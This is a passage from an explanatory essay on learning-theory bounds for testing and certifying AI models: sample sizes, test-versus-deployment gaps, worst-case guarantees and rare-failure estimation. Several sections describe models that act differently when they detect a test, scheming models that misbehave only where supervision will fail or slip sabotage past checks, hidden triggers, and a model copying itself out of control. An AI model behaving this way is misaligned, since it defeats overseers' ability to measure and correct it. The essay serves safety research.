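A pass-or-fail version is much cheaper. The developer chooses a margin γ, samples n requirements and tests the model on k fresh examples for each. The model passes only if its measured loss is at or below the threshold on every one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives k = 35 and n = 600, or 21,000 examples in all.

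1. Take a requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 35 examples fail to reveal the violation with probability at most e^(−2 × 35 × 0.1²) = e^(−0.7), which is just under one half.
2. If the model violates more than 1% of the population this badly, each sampled requirement exposes it with probability of at least about 0.5%.
3. The chance that all 600 requirements miss the problem is then at most e^(−600 × 0.00503), or 4.9%.

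The test is wrong about individual requirements nearly half the time, but it still works because one detection among the 600 is enough. If requirements are hard to write, the developer can use fewer and test each more thoroughly. By the same calculation, 333 requirements with 115 examples each would also be enough, for a total of about 38,000 examples. This approach needs at least 300 requirements, however many examples the developer uses.

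The check guarantees that a model that violates more than 1% of the requirements in the population by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because if a developer's training process produced only bad models, every model that passed would be bad.

A model can also pass while violating many requirements by less than 0.1, or up to 1% of them by any amount. Because each requirement limits an average loss, a model can meet it and still fail disastrously on individual inputs.

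A good model can also easily fail. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of 5% and the model's true rate is 1% on each. With 35 examples per requirement, two failures are enough to exceed the limit, which happens about 4.8% of the time. Over 600 requirements, the model would fail about 29 by chance, so it would almost never pass the whole test. With 200 examples per requirement, it would pass more than 99% of the time, but the test would need 120,000 examples.

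Developers whose model fails may be tempted to adjust it and try again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua specify that if the test is used to change or select the model, it needs further independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection. Using fresh requirements for each attempt is not quite enough if there are many attempts. If 20 bad models each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Allowing for 20 attempts in advance doubles the number of requirements needed, to about 1,200 per attempt.

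### Which requirements are in the population?

All these guarantees are relative to the population T, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing it well is an open problem. A population full of near-duplicates may leave out something important. If requirements about biological weapons carry half a percent of the population's total weight, a model could violate all of them and still be within the 1% that the certificate permits. The developer can give such requirements more weight, even if the subject rarely comes up in ordinary use, but only after recognising that they matter.

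They suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements from a description of what the developer wants. Running a fixed generator with fresh randomness would provide the independent samples the theorems need. But the generator could have the same blind spots as the model under test, in which case more samples from it would not help.

The certificate also doesn't show how to produce a model that passes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements the model is failing to meet. The result is a mixture that picks at random among the models from all the rounds each time it is used. If some model meets every requirement by some margin, and each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights, this mixture meets all the training requirements. They note that simple bounds on how many training requirements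 are needed for success on unseen ones are possible under restrictive assumptions, such as a finite class of models and exact knowledge of their average loss on each requirement, but they leave the general question open.

### When testing differs from use

The test inputs also have to resemble the ones the model will meet in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a self-driving car whose tests contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows. Two models could drive identically except in snow, where one is always safe and the other always fails. If snow appears in one test in 100,000, a set of 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of containing no snow, in which case both models get the same results. If half of the owner's journeys involve snow, the models' failure rates in use differ by 50 percentage points. Srivastava's theorem implies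 that any estimate of the failure rate in use from these tests is off by at least 11 percentage points on average across the two models.

Testing in snow solves this problem if someone thinks to do it. The problem is harder when the model responds to signs of the test itself. A model that behaves well when a situation looks artificial, and badly otherwise, may never behave badly during testing. The bound of ln(1/δ)/ε still holds for such a model, but only for inputs that look like tests. Sampling more requirements doesn't help if all their inputs look artificial.

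There is recent evidence that models can behave substantially differently in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real situations came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

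A model's belief about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test only approximately matched real situations, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap. Still, a certificate based on this test would have misjudged all six models in the situations that matter, and a model with different beliefs about its tests could just as well look safer than it is.

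A developer could judge a random sample of real interactions instead of using artificial tests. The simple bound then applies to actual use for as long as the model and the way people use it stay the same. But the developer would learn of each failure only after it had happened.

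## When does safety need a worst-case guarantee?

Learning about failures only after they happen is acceptable when each failure does little harm. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A film recommender is low-stakes because its developer can tolerate a thousand bad suggestions while working on a better version. A bound on average error is the right kind of guarantee for it. Other systems may need a guarantee that covers every input.

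### The case for worst-case thinking

Heavy use turns rare failures into regular ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce about one harmful answer a day. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the harm. A developer can apologise for an insult, but cannot take back working instructions for a biological weapon by retraining the model after it has given them out.

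Users also search for failures, and the search can be easy. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round that training). When each model picked its most likely next token at every step, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording also mattered. The researchers estimated one model's chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobia harmfully at about one in a million, but at 19% for a paraphrase of the same question.

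Learning theory usually guarantees success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that the theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, the model is advanced enough to control which cases it fails on.

Suppose a model reviews 100,000 changes to a company's code with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, and ten of those changes would let an intruder in. If the errors fall at random, there is at most about a 10% chance that the model approves at least one of the ten. A model working for the intruder can approve all ten and review everything else perfectly, and its error rate would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the guaranteed limit. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* notes that a system trying to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably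 fail, and that small benchmarks cannot measure those cases.

Yao defends worst-case analysis more broadly. Programmers use the sorting method Quicksort, although it is slow on some lists, because it is fast on nearly all the lists they give it. Yao argues that this reasoning fails for advanced AI because a powerful optimiser does not encounter its inputs at random. If its objective differs from what people want, it will search for the edge cases where the two diverge. Greater capability then makes failures more serious and the system better at finding such cases.

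Much of Yao's argument depends on the system having a misaligned objective, and whether it has one is what a developer wants to find out. But hostile users also look for edge cases, so good average performance isn't enough reassurance even for a model with no objective of its own. The same can be true of Quicksort, which programmers trust for its average speed, if strangers supply the lists.

### Every prompt, or every possible behaviour?

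These arguments justify assuming the worst case over inputs, but not over target behaviours. The lower bound of 1.6 trillion examples for a large network assumes a worst-case target behaviour. An attacker chooses the prompt and a scheming model chooses when to misbehave, but neither changes the behaviour the developer wants, which may be easy to learn.

In the one-bad-prompt class, a developer might want a model that never misbehaves but get one that misbehaves on one of a million equally likely prompts. The model's average error is only one in a million, but anyone who finds the bad prompt can make it fail every time. Trying the prompts one by one would take about 500,000 attempts on average, so the difficulty of the search protects the developer. A small average error gives no protection against someone who planted the trigger, because they already know the prompt and need only one attempt.

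Worries about scheming involve a further assumption about how the model generalises. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the possibility that a model's inductive biases make it behave exactly like an aligned model in training and then pursue harmful goals once deployed. Teaching dimension rests on a similarly pessimistic assumption about the learner. But a developer who fears scheming needs to find evidence against one particular alternative to aligned behaviour, which is a much smaller task than eliminating all 2^(10⁵⁰⁰) ways of labelling the prompts.

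A guarantee for every input can be easy to get if it comes from the system's design. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and one line of ordinary code lowers any dose above a fixed maximum to that maximum. No input can then produce a hundredfold overdose, whatever the network has learned, and proving this takes no labelled examples. But the cap does not prevent a wrong dose below the maximum, and nobody has an equally simple rule for recognising dangerous text.

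### Testing for rare failures

Without such a rule, a developer can at least try to show that failures are very rare. If a model passes every test, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million after about 3 million tests, and below one in a billion after about 3 billion. At 1,000 tests a second, 3 million tests would take 50 minutes and 3 billion would take 35 days. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7 million and 4.7 billion, respectively.

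Judging the results may be harder than running the tests. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 3 million tests produce about 300 false alarms, and 3 billion produce 300,000. Someone has to check every flagged answer to find out whether any are real failures.

The more people use a model, the lower its failure rate must be. To be 95% confident that a model will average less than one failure over a deployment of N uses, a developer needs about 3N tests without a failure. Even then, the chance of at least one failure during the deployment could be as high as 63%. Getting this chance below 1% takes about 300N tests. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, that is 300 billion tests for each day of use. Plain testing therefore cannot rule out a failure that must never happen, unless people use the model very little.

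### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failure rates with fewer runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark from three small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input of a specified kind, such as a string of English words, would make a particular token the model's top prediction. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

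Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each way it can happen 100,000 times more likely, so that it occurs in a tenth of samples. Each occurrence is then weighted by 1/100,000, so 100 occurrences in 1,000 samples give an estimate of 100/(1,000 × 100,000), or one in a million.

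Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the models' internal activity. One method splits the activity on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so that n samples produce n² artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling, and it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event.

The hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output, about 10⁻⁷⁷, by treating the function as random. No feasible search would find a hidden trigger protected by such a function, but a method that examined the model's internals might still detect it. To look for deceptive models, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could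 meet in deployment, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on that distribution.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so estimated its probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

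Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, since a chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. A method that errs towards overestimating the risk may be the better choice for a developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe.

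Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a bad answer. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then used the altered model for importance sampling. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

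By September 2026, this approach had been used to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, while penalising the copy for differing too much from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, mostly by estimating how often a given token would appear anywhere in a short output. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800, even including the computation used to train the copy.

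The copy has to reproduce all the important ways in which the original can fail. If 99% of a model's failures happen in a way that the copy doesn't reproduce, most estimates will be about a hundred times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of the estimate's stability can look good even when this happens. They mostly tested their method on the appearance of tokens because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. It would be much harder to independently calculate the probability that an agent deletes a company's database.

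Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast risk in a larger deployment. They measure each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to project how the highest probability will grow as the number of queries rises. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.0045% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.67% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 10 and 5, so the value halved when the number of queries rose tenfold. If the pattern continues, the value for the riskiest of 10,000 queries will be 2.5, which corresponds to a chance of about 8%.

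When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so its forecasts don't cover an attacker who uses a new kind of prompt. It also needs a trend to extrapolate, and a model with one hidden trigger may not show one, because the probability of harmful behaviour may be zero on every test query and 100% on the trigger.

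It may eventually be possible to estimate such risks without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that approximates how a network transforms the statistics of its inputs from one layer to the next. The method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, but the networks were simple and had random, untrained weights.

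### The case against a worst-case standard

A standard that no system can meet doesn't help people choose between systems. Yao concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail. This puts a model that fails once in ten uses in the same category as one that fails once in a billion. Yao's own benchmark for safety is commercial aviation, which reached about "six nines", or one failure in a million, through a century of learning from crashes. People accept that risk because flying is useful. A model that refuses every request would satisfy a strict ban on harmful answers but would be useless.

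People also make some worst-case assumptions for convenience. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris argues that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. A commenter emphasises one of them, that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. That is a good reason to prove theorems about the worst case, but it is not evidence that a particular deployment needs a worst-case guarantee.

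Many harms require repeated failures, and a bound on the average error rate can prevent these even if the model chooses when to fail. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 customer complaints a month, and the damage is serious only if it gets more than 5,000 wrong. If its error rate over the month is at most 1%, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however it distributes them. The bound has to hold for the real complaints, though, so the developer must keep checking a random sample of them.

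UK AISI relies on a similar idea in its outline of a safety argument for *debate*, a training method in which honesty is meant to be the winning strategy. One claim a developer would have to defend is that answering correctly most of the time is enough for safety. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single one is decisive, but says that settings where one dishonest output could cause harm need something more robust.

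Other safeguards can limit what a single failure does. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action one time in a million, and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those actions. If the two failures are independent, a harmful action gets through one time in a billion. Establishing both rates with 95% confidence overall takes about 3.7 million tests of the model and 3,700 of the check, instead of 3 billion tests of the two together.

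That calculation is sound for accidents but not for sabotage. A model that proposes harmful actions only when the check will miss them gets all of them through, so the combined rate is still one in a million. Making the damage reversible is a more robust safeguard. For instance, a company with good backups can restore a deleted database whether the deletion was accidental or deliberate, as long as the model could not delete the backups too.

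### Which deployments fit each view?

An average-case guarantee suits recommendations, draft translations and routine customer service, where mistakes are small and people can correct them. It also suits much programming work, as long as the model has no access to live systems and someone tests the code before anyone relies on it.

A public chatbot needs only good average behaviour on ordinary questions, but its developer should aim for acceptable behaviour on every prompt about biological weapons. Millions of strangers choose those prompts, one successful attempt may be enough to cause harm, and nobody can take the answer back. Testing cannot prove that the chatbot will behave acceptably on every prompt. Angell and colleagues' results with repeated sampling also suggest limiting how many times a user can retry a dangerous request.

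Safety most needs a worst-case guarantee when a capable model can take irreversible actions that nobody checks in time. UK AISI's example is automated AI research, where a single error could allow a model to copy itself out of its developer's control. Such a model may predict better than its supervisors which mistakes they will miss. No one can yet guarantee the behaviour of a large language model on every input, so the practical option is to withhold whatever access would make one failure catastrophic.

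## Which theoretical questions could change how AI systems are trained and tested?

A proof that cut the worst-case requirement for a large network to a few trillion examples would not change how any developer trains or tests a model. The formula ln(1/δ)/ε is mathematically much simpler, but developers can use it to calculate how many tests to run.

A theoretical question is useful to developers if its answer depends on something they can measure or alter, the answer leads to testable predictions, and a different answer would change a decision. Several open questions in learning theory nearly meet this standard, though the answers so far come mostly from small or idealised systems.

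### Picking a good answer

VC dimension measures how hard it is to label every input correctly. A developer who samples several answers from a model and shows the user one has the easier task of picking a good answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduced a measure for this task.

In this setting, every answer is either good or bad, and for almost every prompt the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. The learner sees m random prompts, each with k sampled and labelled answers. It then receives k answers to a new prompt and has to pick a good one. The *reward class* is the set of possible rules for which answers are good.

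The *alignment dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number d of answer pairs that can meet two conditions. Both answers in a pair must respond to the same prompt, and however someone picks a winner in each pair, some rule in the class must make all the winners good and all the losers bad.

Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with a cautious answer and a bold one. The cautious answer is always good, and the bold answers can be good or bad in any pattern, so the class of possible rules has infinite VC dimension. Its alignment dimension is zero, because no rule in the class makes a bold answer good and the cautious one bad. The learner needs no training examples. If each sampled answer has at least a probability γ of being good, the learner samples ln(1/ε)/γ answers and picks a cautious one if there is one. If all the answers are bold, the bold answer is good unless the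 sample contains no good answer, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, ten answers are enough.

The more obvious approach of learning which answers are good and then picking one can fail here. The training data contain no information about bold answers to new prompts, so the learner may rate them all as good and choose them over cautious ones.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed at this task, for every rule in the class and every suitable base model, exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Their method learns to compare answers in pairs, then picks the answer that wins the most comparisons. Suppose three of ten answers are good and the learner judges every good–bad pair correctly. Each good answer beats all seven bad ones, while a bad answer can beat at most the other six, so the answer with the most wins is good. The number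 of training prompts needed grows roughly as k²d/ε.

The proof that an infinite alignment dimension prevents learning resembles the no-free-lunch proof.

1. Take d pairs of the kind in the definition, make them equally likely to come up, and choose the winner of each by tossing a coin. Some rule in the class matches the result.
2. The training data contain mk answers, so they reveal the winners of at most mk pairs. If d is at least 4mk², there is at least a 75% chance that all k answers to a new prompt come from other pairs.
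3. In that case, whichever answer the learner picks is bad with probability one half. Its average error is therefore at least 3/8, and for at least one rule the error is ⅛ or more with probability at least 2/7.

With 10,000 training prompts and ten answers to each, four million pairs are enough for this argument. If the dimension is infinite, there are enough pairs however much data the developer collects.

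The new measure is still very large for a fully flexible reward model. If a network can label 5 × 10¹¹ answers in every possible way and those answers form pairs, its alignment dimension is at least 2.5 × 10¹¹. The result is more useful as a guide to design, because a developer may need far fewer labels if the model always has an acceptable fallback, such as passing the question to a person. A refusal is often not an acceptable fallback. The theorem also assumes that every sampled answer is labelled good or bad, whereas developers usually collect comparisons between two answers, a case that Hanneke and colleagues leave open.

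### How many requirements are enough?

A developer who trains on a list of requirements needs to know how many requirements the list should include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this number the *proxy complexity* of learning, and finding it for realistic models is the main problem they leave open.

If the developer knows the model's exact average loss on each requirement, the finite-class formula applies with requirements in place of examples, but for the trillion-parameter network it again gives a quadrillion requirements. A more useful bound would account for how requirements overlap. Suppose 1,000 requirements fall into 20 equal families, and a model that learns to meet one member of a family meets the rest. About 72 random requirements are then enough, on average, to include every family. If the requirements are all unrelated, meeting 900 of them is no evidence that the model will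 meet the other 100. The number needed therefore depends on which requirements the model generalizes between, and these may not be the ones that look similar to people.

A developer can measure this by training on 10, 30, 100 and 300 requirements and recording how many held-out requirements the model violates at each size. If violations keep falling, the developer has a reason to write more requirements, while a flat curve suggests that the developer needs a different kind of requirement or explanations of the existing ones. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot training seems to be an example of a flat curve, since it didn't improve results on broader audits. A theory that could predict the rest of the curve from its first few points would save developers work.

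An AI system that writes requirements could also study the model's failures and target its weak points. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect such a generator to find more informative requirements, but their theorems assume a fixed generator. Their training method also takes a lot of compute. Under their theorem, about 32,000 rounds are sufficient to meet 1,000 training requirements with 95% confidence and a net margin of 0.1, and each round trains a model.

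### Predicting sample size from inductive bias

Given the probability that random weights produce a behaviour, the Occam bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient to learn it. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) uses a similar probability to estimate how many examples are necessary.

They study *Bayesian* networks, which start with a distribution over random weights and shift it towards weights that fit the examples. Researchers often use these as a stand-in for networks after long, noisy training. If a random network closely matches the target with probability p, the number of examples must be at least about

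(2κ/s) × ln(1/p).

Here s is a random network's average squared error on the training examples, and κ controls how much error training tolerates. The bound holds because each example can increase the weight on good solutions by only a limited factor. If 2κ equals s and p is e^(−1000), learning takes at least 1,000 examples.

Since p is far too small to measure by sampling, Rubin and colleagues estimate it by comparing several ways a network could organise its internals to match the target. One of their targets is a cubic function of a single direction in a space of d dimensions. A three-layer network that learns no internal features needs on the order of d³ examples. This falls to the order of d if some of its units specialise in the relevant direction and its layers are about as wide as the input. With d = 100, the two figures are a million and 100, ignoring constant factors. For an attention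 layer, a basic component of language models, they predict that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the context length, so four times the context requires twice the data.

Both predictions held in experiments on small networks. Developers also choose the width and context length of their models. But the inputs in these two experiments were random numbers, the targets were simple polynomials, and much of the calculation is heuristic. The bound can also become vacuous when training tolerates almost no error. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained rather than random weights, so the relevant p would be the chance of the wanted behaviour given what the model learned in pretraining. With a reliable way to estimate that chance, developers could work out how much data to collect before paying for it.

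### When a simpler wrong answer wins

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, addresses which of several possible solutions a learner tends to reach. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that alignment depends on understanding this. Most alignment methods change the training data, which shape the structures that form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Two models can do equally well in training and still contain different structures.

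For a Bayesian learner with n examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n,

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest cost. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures complexity and is lower for simpler solutions. A simpler but less accurate solution therefore wins for as long as n/ln n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.

Suppose the intended behaviour has a λ that is higher by 100 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per example than a simpler, wrong behaviour. The learner then favours the wrong behaviour until it has about 1.4 million examples. The loss gap is small because cases that separate the two behaviours are rare. If the developer makes those cases ten times as common and the gap rises to 0.01, the learner favours the intended behaviour after about 117,000 examples, assuming that λ doesn't change. So a learner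 with too few examples can settle on another behaviour even when the intended one fits the data best, and better-chosen examples can help more than a larger dataset.

Simplicity can also favour the better solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers on small regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The formula predicts this order as data accumulate, although it is for Bayesian learners and the networks learned by gradient descent.

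No one has worked out λ for "be honest" or "tell the grader what it wants to hear" in a large model. One question UK AISI lists is whether local learning coefficients, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty. Answering it would be a good test of the theory. If the coefficients can predict such changes, a developer would have a reason to stop a training run or change its data before a problem appeared.

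### Classes with small teaching sets

An infinite class can have a very small teaching set if its behaviours share enough structure. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, describe a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards, but a teacher can convey the rule using two of them.

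The learner scores each slot as a × (slot number) + b × (number of edges) and picks the slot with the highest score. The values of a and b are unknown, so its hypothesis class is infinite.

1. On one board, the teacher picks a diamond in slot 1 although slot 6 holds one with a single edge fewer. The learner can conclude that b is greater than 5a.
2. On another, the teacher picks the rightmost of several equally good diamonds, so a must be positive.
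3. Any a and b that meet both conditions give the right choice on every board. One extra edge always outweighs the slot number, and the slot number only breaks ties.

This learner may choose any weights that fit the demonstrations, even the least helpful ones, so the guarantee is still worst-case over that choice. The saving comes from a restricted class. The teacher also has to know exactly which features the learner uses, and some setting of the weights must produce the target behaviour.

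A scoring rule this simple doesn't always help so much. In another example from Bharti and colleagues, with three features and 43 states, the teacher has to demonstrate 22 of the states. They also prove that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. However, a fast method can find a set whose size is within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of actions of the smallest possible.

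The same two boards could also be used to test an agent. If the agent uses those features and strictly prefers the right slot on both boards, it will choose correctly on all 15,624. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea as a "driver's test" for agents whose values are a weighted sum of known features. The paper counts an agent as aligned if everything optimal by its own values is also optimal by the human's. For a rational agent that shares the human's features, a short test can establish this exactly if the tester can ask about the agent's weights, its rewards, the value it places on situations and actions, or its preferences between courses of action.

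Watching what an agent does is not enough to verify its alignment exactly. For example, an agent that is indifferent between a safe route and a dangerous one might take the safe route every time during the test. But Brown and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a tester who can design the test environments may need only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments, provided the tester observes the agent's whole policy in both.

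These results depend on a strong but testable assumption about the agent. If the agent passed the exam and then made a single wrong choice on another board, that would prove it wasn't choosing by those features and weights. For a language model, the open question is whether its decisions on some narrow task depend on a few features that researchers can identify. If so, a short exam could replace thousands of random tests for that task. The exam also needs truthful answers, and a scheming model could report the preferences of an aligned one.

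### From few errors to none

Where a single error could be catastrophic, theory could help by establishing how many more examples it takes to get from a few errors to none. The one-bad-prompt class shows how large that number can be.

Suppose an opponent chooses the prompts one at a time, and the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. A learner that predicts "acceptable" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the bad prompt. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the most mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner, so here it is 1.

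Avoiding even that mistake takes far more supervision. Suppose the learner acts only when all the behaviours that fit its examples agree, and asks a person otherwise. If the target is in the class and the person answers correctly, the learner never errs. But if the target is "never misbehaves", the learner has to ask about every one of a million prompts, so the number of questions equals the teaching dimension.

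UK AISI's research agenda includes several such questions. One is whether a system can decline to answer unsafe or uncertain questions while keeping its total losses within a limit. UK AISI also asks whether the Littlestone dimension would predict resistance to jailbreaks better if it were adapted to learners that may give several labels when unsure. Other problems are how to restrict what a system can do in the small fraction of cases where it fails, and whether corrections like those used in training could be applied to candidate actions before the system carries one out. A positive answer to any of these could let a developer give a model access that would otherwise be too risky.

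Some of the problems come from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who aims, in her *learning-theoretic agenda*, to define mathematically what an agent is and what it can learn. One concerns *traps*, which are irreversible events. Standard theory limits an agent's *regret*, which is how much more it loses in total than the best strategy would. If regret grows as the square root of the number of decisions, it is about 1,000 after a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision. That guarantee is possible only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If its tenth decision destroys everything it was supposed to protect, it may lose on all the remaining 999,990.

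UK AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret stays low even when there are traps and the real environment is not one the agent had considered. Such a result would need some assumption about what the agent knows beforehand. For example, if an agent must press one of two identical buttons and one is fatal, no algorithm can do better than chance without prior information about the buttons.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal by Kosoy, also describes a theory of *compositional* learning, which would explain how learners exploit regularities built from smaller parts. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations. If each combination has its own unrelated answer, a learner needs about a billion labels, but if the answer combines 30 simple parts, the learner may need only a few labels for each part. A theory that identified which real tasks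 have this structure would bear directly on exponential estimates like Sahoo and colleagues' 2^d.

The programme is small. When Kosoy's team sought funding for a third researcher, it had two members and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The proposal raised nothing. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says the work doesn't focus on deep learning, which current models are built on, because nobody understands it mathematically. Neural networks presumably succeed because real problems belong to some learnable class, but no one can yet describe that class.

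### Would experiments give the answers sooner?

Sceptics can point out that deep learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of generalisation, so experiments may be enough for alignment too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Others think that a deep understanding of these models is out of reach, and that safeguards and policy are a better use of effort. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models, but accept that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

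The sceptics are probably right about any question where a developer can easily observe the outcome. Developers don't need a theorem to measure how well a model meets held-out requirements, and the successes with documents and written reasons came from experiments. The case for theory is stronger where the important failure is too rare or harmful to observe, or where a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Kosoy adds that AI systems able to defend against dangerous ones would have to plan in situations far from any human example, and doubts that present methods would keep them aligned there.

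Kosoy also told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably still decades away, which would leave time to develop a theory. If such AI is much closer, developers will have to rely mostly on experiments. But AI may also speed up the mathematics. Hanneke and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to correct their paper, improve its bounds and simplify its proofs.
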